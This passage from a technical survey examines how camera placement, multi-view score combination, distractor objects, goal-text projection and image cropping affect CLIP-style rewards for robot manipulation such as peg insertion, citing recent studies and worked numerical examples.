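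Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the humanoid results come from three training runs per setting and the standard deviations often exceed 100 points. On Sit_Hard, the 33-point advantage over the best camera and the 98-point advantage over the 90-degree camera are both well within the noise. The standard deviation for Slide at 0 degrees is exactly zero, so that entry may come from a single run.

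In another humanoid task, where thin poles often hide parts of the body, MVR scored 956, compared with 602 for the task reward alone. The test had no single-camera version, so it doesn't show how much the extra camera angles contributed to the difference.

The benefit was smaller for robot arms. On ten Meta-World tasks with five runs each, MVR succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the task reward alone, 47% with an added image-text reward and 51% with an adapted version of RoboCLIP. Every method that used the same learning algorithm solved three of the ten tasks perfectly. MVR beat the task reward alone on four tasks, tied on five and did worse on one. When pulling a peg out sideways, it succeeded 60% of the time, the same as the image-text reward and less than RoboCLIP's 80%. With five runs, one extra success can change a task's result by 20 points, so these results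 don't show that several views help with manipulation.

MVR also depends on the simulator's state. On a real table, someone would have to measure the peg's position before f could use it, which is the work that an image-text reward is supposed to avoid.

### Overhead, side and wrist cameras

The table below uses the geometry of the peg task to compare what each camera position can contribute. It assumes the lens from the earlier depth calculation and an image 224 pixels wide. The overhead camera points straight down from 55 cm, and the side camera is level with the block at the same distance. The wrist camera points down at the block from 15 cm when the peg is resting on top of the block.

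| Camera | Peg 1 cm across the side camera's view | Peg 1 cm toward the side camera | Peg 3 cm lower, as when inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Peg shifts 3.5 pixels | Peg shifts 3.5 pixels | Peg looks 0.4 pixel narrower |
| Side | Peg shifts 3.5 pixels | Peg looks 0.13 pixel wider | Peg shifts 10.6 pixels |
| Wrist | Block shifts 13 pixels | Block shifts 13 pixels | Block looks 25% larger |

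An overhead camera is useful for lining up the peg with the hole, but it gives almost no information about whether the peg went in. The hand is also directly above the peg for most of the episode, where it can block the camera's view. A side camera shows the peg's height clearly, but not whether a hovering peg is too close to the camera or too far away. Together, the two views cover all three directions.

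A wrist camera makes the peg appear larger. From 15 cm away, the peg is 26 pixels wide and its end covers about 1.3% of the image instead of 0.1%. But the held peg stays in nearly the same place in every image while the block and table move behind it, so much of the change in the embedding comes from the background. The peg also still blocks the view of the hole.

Heo and colleagues' results suggest that robots rely heavily on the wrist camera's close view. On a set of long tasks, one policy's average success rate was 49.0% when they moved the main camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. The comparison is rough because the two sets of camera movements weren't equivalent. The results also reflect what this policy had learned to use, and a reward model might use something else.

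MVR directly tested adding a wrist camera to the reward. Average success on the ten Meta-World tasks was about the same with the wrist camera (51%) as without it (54%). Success rose from 60% to 80% on both unplugging the peg and pushing an object around a wall, but fell from 50% to 20% on pushing a block backward. Luo and colleagues conclude that the wrist view helps when success depends on contact between the hand and the object. This is plausible, but each of the two gains could come from a single additional successful run.

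Evidence from reward models trained on robot data is more favorable to using several views. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates progress from wrist and third-person cameras. They tested it on 180 recordings of a real robot stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, with equal numbers of successes, partial successes and failures. The model judged 92.8% of the recordings correctly with several views and 83.9% with one. Tan, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to occlusion, such as a hand covering the block during stacking.

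This test is the most relevant to near misses because a third of the recordings were partial successes. The study also trained policies with the reward model, but its main ablation kept the cameras the same, so that ablation doesn't show whether the extra views improved learning.

Several close-up cameras don't necessarily replace a wider one. In *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026), the robot's head camera was the best single camera for estimating progress, while the arm cameras probably had a partial or blocked view. Combining all three did better still, with an average error of 4.11% on a cabinet task, compared with 5.90% for the head camera alone.

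Before training a policy, an engineer can film the same inserted pegs and near misses from several positions and choose the position where the reward best separates the two. The policy doesn't have to use that camera. If the reward is needed only for training, the engineer can remove the extra cameras afterward.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to use two cameras is to compute a reward from each and average them. Taking the lower of the two is stricter, since a state gets a high reward only if its rewards from both cameras are high. The following example uses invented scores between 0 and 1, and assumes the near miss can't be distinguished from success in camera B's view.

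| State | Camera A | Camera B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, both views clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Near miss, visible to A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Inserted, gripper blocks A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

Averaging across the two cameras halves the gap between success and the near miss, from 0.5 to 0.25, while taking the minimum keeps the full gap. The minimum also makes false positives less likely, because a policy that earns a falsely high reward from one camera by holding its hand in front of the object would have to do the same for the other camera at the same time. However, it produces more false negatives, because one blocked view can lower the reward for a real success.

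Differences between camera views can also distort the minimum score across cameras. If camera B scores every state 0.05 lower than camera A, the minimum always comes from B. An engineer would first have to put the cameras' scores on a common scale, for example by matching them for known successes and failures. Neither MVR nor *AnyviewMeter*, described below, tested the minimum.

Choosing a camera at random gives the same expected reward as averaging over the cameras, but with more noise. If the scores of different cameras for the same state have a standard deviation of 0.03, and success scores 0.002 above the near miss, the average of 225 randomly chosen views still has a standard error of 0.002, as large as that difference. MVR can tolerate this noise because it trains f on many episodes before the policy uses f. It would be much harder to train a policy directly on the raw score from a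 random camera at each step.

In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that averaging across cameras can do worse than using a single good one. They tested Robometer, a model trained on robot videos to estimate progress, on a task in which an arm picks up a cube. The correlation between its estimates and the actual progress was 0.788 with the best camera, 0.434 when they averaged the best and worst cameras, and 0.501 when they averaged all five.

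On a peg-insertion task, giving more weight to the camera with the clearest view did worse than weighting all cameras equally, with a correlation of 0.646 compared with 0.743. One possible reason is that a camera can show most of the peg without showing the part that determines success.

### Reading the images together

Both rules in the example give the near miss and the blocked success the same reward, because each camera's image has already been reduced to a single number. A low score can result from either a failure or a gripper blocking the view. A model that receives both images can distinguish these cases, and it can combine the alignment visible from overhead with the height visible from the side.

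Tu and colleagues changed Robometer to work this way. The original model reads its input in order, so the first camera's image can't draw on the second camera's image from the same moment. They removed this restriction for images taken at the same time. They also gave the model each camera's geometry by attaching to every patch six numbers that describe the line from the camera through that patch. Two patches can show the same point only if their lines meet, and even then something could block one of the views.

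They fine-tuned a separate model for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average error for peg insertion, in percentage points of task progress. The columns describe the camera whose position varied. In the two-camera rows, a second camera stayed in place.

| Method | Directions used in training | Just outside them | Far outside them | Narrower lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 5.87 | 8.93 | 11.17 | 5.18 |
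| Two cameras, scores averaged | 5.15 | 6.54 | 7.62 | 4.85 |
| Two cameras, read together | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.14 | 2.88 |

Processing the images together reduced error by 41% to 59% compared with averaging. Most of this reduction probably came from sharing information between the images, and less from the added geometry. On the cube task, the model without geometry had an error of 3.71 points for the most distant directions, compared with 3.35 for the full model.

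The geometry had a clearer effect with only one camera. On the cube task, it reduced the error by 14% to 27%, and the estimates for the same state varied less between cameras. This helps with view sensitivity, but Tu and colleagues point out that knowing a camera's position can't recover information missing from its image.

One study compared a fixed camera and a wrist camera on three real-robot tasks with cups. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two cameras had similar errors of 10.4 and 10.7 points, respectively. Using both cameras helped little when their scores were averaged, with an error of 10.3 points. The error fell to 8.1 points when the model read both images together and could compare them.

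These results don't show that the model would catch a near miss. In the simulated tests, the error calculation excluded failed episodes, and the real-robot recordings contained no failures. The researchers ran each training comparison once and didn't train a policy with the reward.

Combining camera views in one input also seems to require a model trained to use them together. One variant of MVR combined videos from all four angles and passed them to ViCLIP without fine-tuning it for such input. The average return on Sit_Hard was 511, about the same as with no visual reward and far below the 757 with randomly chosen angles.

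CLIP accepts only one image at a time, so an image-text reward would have to combine several views into one picture. A prompt in *SOLE-R1* (2026) does this for a question-answering model and instructs it to estimate progress conservatively when unsure. With CLIP's pooled embedding, a grid of views worsens the small-object problem, because each view in a two-by-two grid gets only 112 by 112 pixels and the peg shrinks from 7 pixels wide to 3.5.

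## Distractor objects and irrelevant motion

A distractor is an object or motion that is irrelevant to the task but changes the embedding. Even a small distractor can affect the embedding more than the peg does, since the peg's effect is very small by the dilution argument. A distractor does harm when it raises the scores of some states more than others, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking of states.

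### Background, moving objects and the arm

A constant background, such as the table or an unmoved toolbox, usually does the least harm. If the embedding had a constant norm and were the sum of a fixed background part and a task-dependent part, the background would add a constant to every score, like the offset from a fixed camera.

Real encoders only approximate this, because their attention layers mix the background with everything else. Rocamonde and colleagues found that a scene's appearance can matter even if it never changes during training. With their standard simulated humanoid, the kneeling policy succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures on the robot and the background raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Because the robot's texture changed too, the background may account for only part of the improvement.

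An unrelated change in the scene, such as a person walking behind the table, can lower the reward without resembling the goal text. Suppose the change adds a component to the image embedding that is one-fifth as long as the original embedding and at right angles to both it and the goal text embedding. The dot product with the goal text stays the same, but the image embedding gets longer, so a cosine of 0.300 falls to 0.294. That drop is larger than the 0.002 gap between success and the near miss in the invented peg rewards from the first section.

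People walking past at random add noise that favors no policy and averages out over many episodes. A mug that the arm can push out of the picture is a bigger problem, because the policy can learn to push it to raise its reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what a robot can control from what it can't in a model that predicts the effects of actions. With two visual distractors in the scene, it was the only method in the comparison that didn't collapse on any of four tasks. A reward must also distinguish the peg from the mug and the arm, since the robot can control all three.

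The arm is the hardest distractor to deal with because its position correlates with progress. The hand has to be above the block to insert the peg, so a reward that responds only to the arm will rise during a successful approach. If the arm is in the same pose in a success and a near miss, it adds about the same amount to both scores. In practice, the pose varies between episodes, and training pushes the policy toward whichever pose scores highest.

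### Goal texts that match the wrong thing

The caption "a peg inserted in a hole" names two objects that are visible from the first frame. They add roughly the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the ranking. Only the words "inserted in" distinguish success from a near miss, and the tests with swapped colors showed that CLIP's cosine similarity poorly captures how the words in a caption relate to each other.

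Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a red cube. With one text for the whole task, the reward was nearly flat for most of the episode, and the policy never succeeded. They then used three texts in turn, for moving above the cube, pinching it and lifting it, with a simple rule to choose the text. The policy then succeeded in 94% of test episodes. All three texts mention the red cube, so the gain had to come from the other words or from the switching. The rule uses the distance between gripper and cube from the simulator, so some of the gain may not come from the images.

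The goal text can also match the wrong object. *Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that grasps whatever object a person names. The robot photographs the table from many angles, attaches CLIP features from the image patches to points in a 3D model, and looks for a grasp where the features match the query. The query "black screwdriver" matched other black objects more strongly than the screwdriver, and "mug on a can of spam" matched the can more strongly than the mug. "Blue screwdriver" also matched a blue bowl.

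The robot succeeded on 31 of 50 queries. Shen and colleagues attribute 13 of the 19 failures to CLIP treating a query as an unordered bag of words, and the other six to badly placed grasps. Queries about spatial relations succeeded four times out of ten, compared with seven out of ten for color and for material. But general queries such as "mug" also succeeded only four times out of ten, even though word order doesn't matter in a one-word query. Bad grasps may explain some of those failures.

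This system used patch features, so pooling can't explain the confusion. It chose grasps instead of computing a reward, but a reward for "a mug on a can of spam" could have the same weakness. The can alone could raise the score before the robot touches the mug.

### Goal-baseline regularization

Cropping can remove a distractor before the encoder processes the image, while the corrections below work on the embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues use a second, baseline text that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

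Let v̂, ĝ and b̂ be the embeddings of the image, the goal text and the baseline text, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b̂ and ĝ. The regularized reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(\hat v) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat v - \hat g \big\rVert^2$$

where proj_L gives the nearest point on the line, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine reward. Now split the difference between v̂ and ĝ into a component p along the line and a component q at right angles to it. The formula becomes

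$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(p^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 q^2\big)$$

At α = 0.8, the squared sideways distance is reduced to 4% of its original value. The table applies this reduction to four frames with invented coordinates.

| Frame | p | q | Cosine reward | Reward at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.855 |
| Inserted | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.420 | 0.900 |
| Inserted, with a mug that shifts the embedding sideways | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.315 | 0.896 |
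| Near miss, with a distractor that shifts it along the line | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.455 | 0.935 |

The mug lowers the cosine reward of a real success below that of the near miss, and the correction restores the right order. The correction doesn't help with the distractor in the last row, which could be a second block with a peg already in it. That frame scores 0.035 higher than the one with the inserted peg, with or without the correction.

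At α = 1, only p matters, and for fixed texts p depends only on the image's similarity to the goal minus its similarity to the baseline. Anything that raises both similarities equally cancels out. A good baseline should therefore mention everything in view from the start, as in "a robot arm, a peg and a block with a hole". Ateş and colleagues did this with "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table".

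On the kneeling task, regularization brought the rewards closer to human labels for all four sizes of CLIP model, and it had the largest effect on small models. However, the humanoid policies that succeeded were trained without it. Rocamonde and colleagues advise against α = 1 because the direction between the two texts may miss something relevant.

### Task direction projection

Zhou and colleagues, whose scene-view decomposition makes the reward less sensitive to the camera, also use a projection to reduce distractors. MARVL takes its direction from two images, one from the start of a stage and one showing its goal. If v₀ and v₊ are their embeddings and v_t is the current one, then

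$$d = v_+ - v_0, \qquad v'_t = v_0 + \Big(\alpha\,\frac{d\,d^\top}{\lVert d\rVert^2} + (1-\alpha)\,I\Big)(v_t - v_0)$$

where I is the identity matrix. Changes along d pass through unchanged, and changes at right angles to d shrink by a factor of 1 − α. MARVL uses α = 0.8, so a mug that moves the embedding sideways by 0.3 moves the result by only 0.06. The method applies a similar projection to the goal text, with "robot arm" as the baseline, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two results.

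Zhou and colleagues show that this multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1/(1 − α)², or 25 at α = 0.8. In their proof, they define signal as any change along d and noise as everything else. That definition can be wrong for the peg, because the arm moves between the start and goal images and d therefore contains its motion.

Suppose that moving the arm from its start pose to its final pose shifts the embedding by 1, and inserting the peg shifts it by 0.1 in a perpendicular direction. Together, these shifts give d = (1, 0.1). The following values measure progress along d, scaled so that the goal image has a value of 1.

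| Frame | Arm shift | Peg shift | Progress along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss, arm in final pose | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Inserted, arm in final pose | 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 |
| Inserted, arm 2% short of final pose | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.980 |

The near miss scores above an inserted peg if the arm is slightly out of place. The projection also shrinks the difference between success and the near miss in the first two dimensions of this example from 0.1 to about 0.02, because most of that difference is perpendicular to d. It removes the mug's effect and most of the peg's, but keeps the arm's. A text direction that pointed only along the peg's axis would remove the arm's effect, but real text directions are unlikely to isolate the peg so completely.

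Splitting the task into stages helps, because the arm moves less within each stage. An engineer could also use a near miss as the start image, with the arm in the same pose as in the goal image, so that the direction d would mostly reflect the peg.

### What the projection adds, and what it can't restore

When Zhou and colleagues removed the projection, the policies still reached the same final success rates but learned more slowly. In a separate test on opening a drawer, the unprojected reward (α = 0) led to both slower learning and lower final performance. Very high values of α made the results vary more between runs.

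The main ablation makes sense because MARVL multiplies the visual reward by only 0.05 before adding it to the simulator's reward of 1 for a true success. The visual reward can therefore speed up exploration, while the simulator's reward determines what counts as success. Without the simulator's reward, a poor projection might be more harmful.

A projection can amplify a weak component by shrinking the others, but it can't restore detail that the encoder dropped. Ateş and colleagues found a related limit when they varied α in their cube task. Higher values widened the reward's range, but the curves for different values nearly coincided after rescaling. Once the cube was off the table, the reward varied with visual noise and gave no useful signal about the cube's height.

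MARVL also needs a start image and a goal image for each stage. Zhou and colleagues automated this step with a language model that splits the instruction into stages and an image editor that draws the goal for each one. On a button-pressing task, policies trained with generated goals learned faster than those trained with goals from the simulator, though with more variation during training. For the peg, the image editor would have to draw the goal precisely enough to distinguish an inserted peg from one a centimeter away.

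The system moves to the next stage when the current image's cosine similarity to the goal image passes 0.997. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 0.077 apart and still pass. The dilution estimate for the end of the peg was about 0.001, so a near miss could plausibly pass this check, although MARVL's fine-tuned encoder may respond more strongly than that estimate suggests.

### Tests with added distractors

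Several recent studies add distractors under controlled conditions, but they test policies, not image-text rewards. *Distracted Robot* (2025) draws objects at random from a set of 61 and lets them hide at most 50% of the target, which partly separates distraction from occlusion. In the real-robot tests of *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), every policy succeeded at least 80% of the time with no distractors. With one, four or seven distractors, the study's object-centered policies did four times as well as the best alternative.

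In *What Matters, When?* (2026), the standard policy failed every trial with mixed distractors, and the separation between picking and placing in its internal state fell to 13.1% of the usual level. An object-centered version of the same policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials in one set and 12 of 20 in another. A reward could similarly lose the separation between success and failure, but the study didn't test this.

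The type of distractor probably matters as much as the number. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) distinguishes random objects, objects similar to the target in meaning and appearance, and objects of the same kind as the target that differ in properties such as color. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that features from MetaCLIP2, a later CLIP-type model, did not respond to random distractors, and illustrates this with heat maps from four scenes. The failures in Shen and colleagues' work involved objects that matched part of the query. Both results are plausible if CLIP features are less affected by a mug beside the peg than by a second peg.

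*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model under changes in lighting and table position, but not with added objects. The model uses CLIP features and learns from demonstration videos with labeled stages. Although it was trained only on videos of the original scenes, policies trained with it still learned their task in the altered ones. The model's training included random color changes and small image shifts, which resemble the changes in the test. The model had trouble with subtle changes, such as a table leg being screwed in.

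*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. The researchers altered the frames that this model scored, for example by drawing keys as lava, but not the agent's own observations, so any slowdown in learning had to come from the scoring. The agent learned fastest with the original frames. The same design would be useful for testing a reward.

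The same approach would work for the peg. An experimenter could pair frames of inserted pegs and near misses with the arm in the same pose, then add an object that hides nothing. Adding it to both frames would show whether it shrinks or reverses the gap between their scores, and adding it only to the near miss would show whether it can make a failure score higher than a success. The test should include a mug, a bolt and a second peg of another color, since a reward unaffected by the mug may still respond to the other peg.

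## Cropping and zooming in on the task

CLIP's preprocessing shrinks the peg from 15 pixels across to 7. An engineer can avoid this loss by cropping a small window from the original 640-by-480 frame and encoding only that. Suppose the window is centered on the hole and measures 120 pixels on a side, covering an area of the table about 16 cm across. Preprocessing then enlarges the window to 224 pixels on a side, and the peg becomes 15 × 224/120 = 28 pixels wide.

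| In the encoder's input | Whole frame | 120-pixel window |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the peg | 7 pixels | 28 pixels |
| Distance between success and the near miss | 3.5 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Share of the image covered by the end of the peg | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Width of an 8 cm hand | 28 pixels | 112 pixels |

By the dilution argument, the end of the peg can now change the reward by up to about 0.015 instead of 0.001. That is still less than a third of the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example. The peg is still narrower than one 32-pixel patch, and the near miss shifts it by less than half a patch in ViT-B/32 and almost a full patch in ViT-B/16.

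The crop window removes the table, the upper arm and anyone walking past, but the hand stays in view. The hand is still four times as wide as the peg and now spans half the image.

### Enlarging an image that has already shrunk

The software has to crop to the window before shrinking the frame. If it shrinks the frame first, the same part of the table is only 56 pixels wide. Enlarging those 56 pixels to 224 also makes the peg 28 pixels wide, but the software interpolates those 28 pixels from 7 instead of 15. If shrinking makes two frames identical, enlarging them keeps them identical, so no encoder can tell them apart.

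Enlargement can still help an encoder use the detail that survived. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, tested this on photographs. Their method shrinks a photograph to 224 pixels and cuts it into nine overlapping windows, each half as wide as the image. It enlarges each window to 224 pixels and encodes it separately with CLIP's ViT-B/16. Instead of the pooled embedding, it uses the 196 patch tokens from each window, and gives each token z the score

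$$s(z) = z \cdot \mu_{\text{object}} - z \cdot \mu_{\text{background}}$$

The two vectors μ are averages over five example photographs in which a mask marks the object. The method then returns the scores to their positions in the photograph and averages them where windows overlap to produce a map of where the object probably is.

The metric is pixel average precision, which is 100% when every object pixel scores above every background pixel. On VOC, a standard photograph collection, the nine windows raised average precision from 44.3% to 64.0% for objects covering less than 5% of the image, and from 19.7% to 45.9% for objects covering less than 1%, which are closer to the peg's size.

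Much of this gain comes from smoothing. The method averages each patch's score with those of its neighbors, which blurs the whole-image map over twice the distance than the crop's map. When Ye and colleagues smoothed both inputs equally, the gap narrowed considerably. The table shows the results with equal smoothing for objects that cover less than 5% of the image.

| Encoder input | VOC | COCO | ADE20K |
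|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph at 224 pixels | 59.3% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| The same 224-pixel image, enlarged to 448 | 61.5% | 38.7% | 34.8% |
| Original photograph, resized to 448 | 62.9% | 40.7% | 36.2% |
| Nine windows cut from the 224-pixel image | 66.4% | 43.5% | 38.3% |

Enlarging the whole shrunken image made little difference. Enlarging separate windows of it added 4 to 7 points, even though this revealed no new detail, perhaps because each window contains less that competes with the object. Using the original pixels added 1 to 2 points at 448 pixels and about 2.5 to 4 points at 640. The study did not test nine windows cut from the original photographs, which is the version a robot should use.

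The test measures how well a model locates an object in a photograph known to contain it. A reward must instead distinguish a success from a near miss, and the peg is visible in both. The score also relies on subtracting the background. When Ye and colleagues scored patches by similarity to the object alone, without smoothing, nine windows did worse than the whole image. An image-text reward is also a plain similarity, so it may benefit less from the windows than the table suggests.

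### From nine windows to one reward

With a grid, the engineer doesn't need to know where the task will happen, but the software must combine nine scores into one reward. Averaging them brings back much of the dilution. An object near the middle of the image appears in four of the nine windows and takes up four times as large a share of each as it does of the full image. After averaging, its effect on the reward is 16/9 of its effect in the full image, or less than double. An object in a corner appears in only one window, so its effect falls to 4/9.

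Taking the highest score avoids this. In *DetailCLIP*, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to merge many windows into one vector, using the similarity of the best-matching window as the target. Taking the highest score suits image search, where a match anywhere in the picture counts. In a reward, however, the policy could exploit a false positive in any of the nine windows. If a second block with a peg already in it stands elsewhere on the table, its window could have the highest score in every frame, and the reward would not depend on the robot's own peg.

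The grid also takes longer. On a fast graphics card, one image took PCLM 7.3 ms and nine windows took 27.4 ms.

### Windows placed by a detector

An object detector can find the object in each frame and place a single window around it. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this approach, called GC-CLIP. CLIP first classifies the whole image and keeps its five best guesses. A detector, OWL-ViT, then returns a box for each guess, and the method keeps the box with the highest detection score. The method enlarges this box and crops the image to it, and CLIP then reclassifies the crop using only the five guesses.

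If the image is w pixels wide and the box is b pixels wide, the window has width

$$b' = b + \alpha\,(w - b)$$

with α set to 0.2 in most experiments. Suppose the peg is 4 cm long, so that its square box is 30 pixels wide, and the detector works on the central 480-pixel square of the frame. The window is then 30 + 0.2 × 450 = 120 pixels wide, the same as in the example above.

The table gives classification accuracy on ImageNetS919, a set of 12,419 photographs, and on the 2,334 whose object box covers at most 20% of the image. In the last column, the method averages the scores from 11 windows, ranging from the tight box to the whole image.

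| Encoder | All sizes, whole image | All sizes, one window | Small objects, whole image | Small objects, one window | Small objects, 11 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 75.0% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 66.9% |

Using one window made almost no difference across objects of all sizes but added 1 to 2.4 points for small objects. The advantage grew as Saranrittichai and colleagues lowered the size limit for small objects toward 5% of the image. Even 5% is about 50 times the share that the peg's end takes up, so the gain for a peg could be larger if the detector finds it. The paper gives the same width for the image and the resized crop, so the crops may have come from images that had already been shrunk. If so, the gains don't include the benefit of cropping from the original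 pixels.

The accuracy figures measure how well objects are named, so a window that helps CLIP recognize a peg may not help it recognize that the peg is in the hole.

### Crops in cluttered grasping

*A Joint Modeling of Vision-Language-Action for Target-oriented Grasping in Clutter* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) directly compared a whole image, a grid and object boxes in a robot experiment, though it tested a policy rather than a reward. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained an arm to pick a named object out of a pile, moving other objects away if necessary. CLIP encoded the camera image and the instruction, and a separate model proposed grasps.

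| CLIP's image input | Simulation, familiar objects | Simulation, new objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 48.1% | 45.3% | not tested |
| Grid of crops | 60.7% | 70.7% | 48.0% |
| One crop per object | 74.3% | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The three policies had the same design, so the crops probably account for most of the difference in simulation. On the real robot, the grid lost much of its advantage. Xu and colleagues suggest that the real background confused the policy. Background fills many of the grid's crops, while object boxes contain less of it.

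These policies learned by trial and error which crops to use, but an image-text reward has no such training. A simpler method in the same study, which is closer to a reward, compared each object's crop with the instruction and reached for the best match. It succeeded 56.0% of the time on the real robot and often picked the wrong object when the target was partly hidden.

In simulation, the boxes came from the simulator's record of which pixels belong to which object. The software discarded any box smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, so the example peg, which is 15 pixels wide, would barely qualify.

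### Fixed windows and learned success classifiers

If the block stays in one place, a fixed window is the simplest choice. The engineer marks a rectangle in the camera image once, and the software cuts the same rectangle from every frame, enlarges it and scores it. This method doesn't rely on a detector that could fail, and the window adds no movement to the image.

Real-robot systems already do something similar, but they pair the close view with a classifier trained on the task. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used software package for training robots directly on hardware. For routing a cable and moving an object between bins, the reward came from a classifier that estimates the probability of success from camera images. Most of the cameras were on the robot's wrist to get close views, and the paper doesn't describe cropping. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials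 of each task. For inserting a component into a circuit board, the task most like the peg, the reward used the gripper's measured position instead of an image. *SymmGrid* (2026), which still uses SERL as a baseline, describes the classifier's reward as 1 when the estimated probability of success is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The successor system, HIL-SERL, used image classifiers for insertion too. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose the cameras for each task, then cropped every camera's image to the area of interest and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels. A person then steered the robot through the task and pressed a button when it was done, which produced about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in roughly five minutes. The researchers trained a small network, built on an encoder pretrained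 on photographs, to tell the two apart.

| Task | Cameras for the policy | Cameras for the reward | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | two wrist | two wrist | 97% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | two wrist, one side | two wrist, one side | 95% |
| Plugging in a USB connector | two wrist, one side | one side | 96% |
| Handing over an object | two wrist, one side | one side | 99% |

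The first three tasks need precise insertion, and the policies reached 100% success on all three after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The classifier's input was smaller than CLIP's, which suggests a good view and labeled failures matter more than the number of pixels once the crop is tight. But human demonstrations and corrections also contributed to the policies' success, and the study didn't compare cropped with uncropped rewards.

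A trained classifier can learn to reject near misses if the labeled failures include them, unlike a zero-shot score, which uses no examples of the task. However, the classifier needs new labels for each task, and often for each new camera position.

A classifier with 97% accuracy can still produce false positives. On 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a classifier that labeled everything a failure would be 83% accurate. If 1% of failed frames were wrongly rewarded, and the errors were independent, a failed episode of 100 frames would have a 63% chance of containing at least one false reward. Luo and colleagues therefore collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes for some tasks.

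SERL offers an automatic version of this correction, called VICE, because a policy can find states that fool a fixed classifier. VICE adds every state the policy visits to the training set as a failure and keeps updating the classifier. This also labels the policy's real successes as failures, so the original success images have to outweigh them. If a near miss and a success look alike in the crop, more updates don't help the classifier tell them apart.

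### What a crop leaves out

A tight crop can remove the context that defines the task. Saranrittichai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the margin α was below about 0.1, perhaps because the object's outline was no longer clear. In one failure, the crop around a distant space shuttle gave too little weight to the ground, and CLIP classified the shuttle as a missile.

This matters most for goals about relations between objects. For "a peg inserted in a hole", the window must show both. If the goal is to put a mug next to a plate 40 cm away, the window must be at least 300 pixels wide. An object the size of the peg would then be about 11 pixels wide in the encoder's input, not much better than 7. Drawing a box around an object or using an encoder that accepts a mask can mark the object without removing its surroundings.

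A fixed window also gives the policy no guidance until something enters it. With a 16 cm window, the reward stays the same while the hand approaches from the other side of the table. The engineer can use the whole frame for the approach and the crop for the insertion, but then needs a reliable rule for switching between them.

Once the hand enters the crop, anything inside it, such as an empty gripper, a bolt or the wrong peg, can raise the score if it resembles the goal text more than an empty hole does. Because the crop enlarges these objects as much as the peg, it can also strengthen these false positives. Ye and colleagues show a similar failure in a photograph of a chair at the edge of the frame. With nine windows, a person's head and clothing outscored the chair, and average precision fell from 59.4% to 1.5%.

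### When the window moves

A change in the detector's crop window can change the reward even when the scene stays the same. Saranrittichai and colleagues took ten random crops of each photograph, each at least 90% as wide as the original. The top predicted class was the same in all ten crops for only about 60% of the photographs. The probability of the correct class averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of around 0.2.

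In a choice between two captions, a rise in one caption's probability from 0.55 to 0.75 corresponds to a change of about 0.009 in the gap between their cosines. In the invented peg example, the rewards for success and the near miss differed by only 0.002. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the reward uses one caption, but they suggest that small movements of the window could hide the difference between success and a near miss.

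A wider margin makes the window steadier. If the detected box grows by 10%, from 30 to 33 pixels, a crop with no margin also grows by 10%, while the 120-pixel window grows by 2.5%. Averaging over several windows also smooths the score. For the peg, it is better to detect the block once, at the start of the episode, and keep the window there. A window that follows the peg shows it at the same place in every frame while the hole moves around it.

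Occlusion causes larger jumps in the score because, when the gripper covers the peg, the detector may find nothing or return a box around a similar object. If the software uses the whole frame when detection fails, it mixes scores from cropped and full images. In the GC-CLIP tests, the average similarity between a correctly classified small object and its caption was about 0.003 higher with guided cropping than without. A policy could exploit a difference of that size by hiding or showing the peg, depending on which gives the higher reward. Keeping the last valid crop window avoids the change of scale, but the peg stays hidden.

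### What no crop can fix

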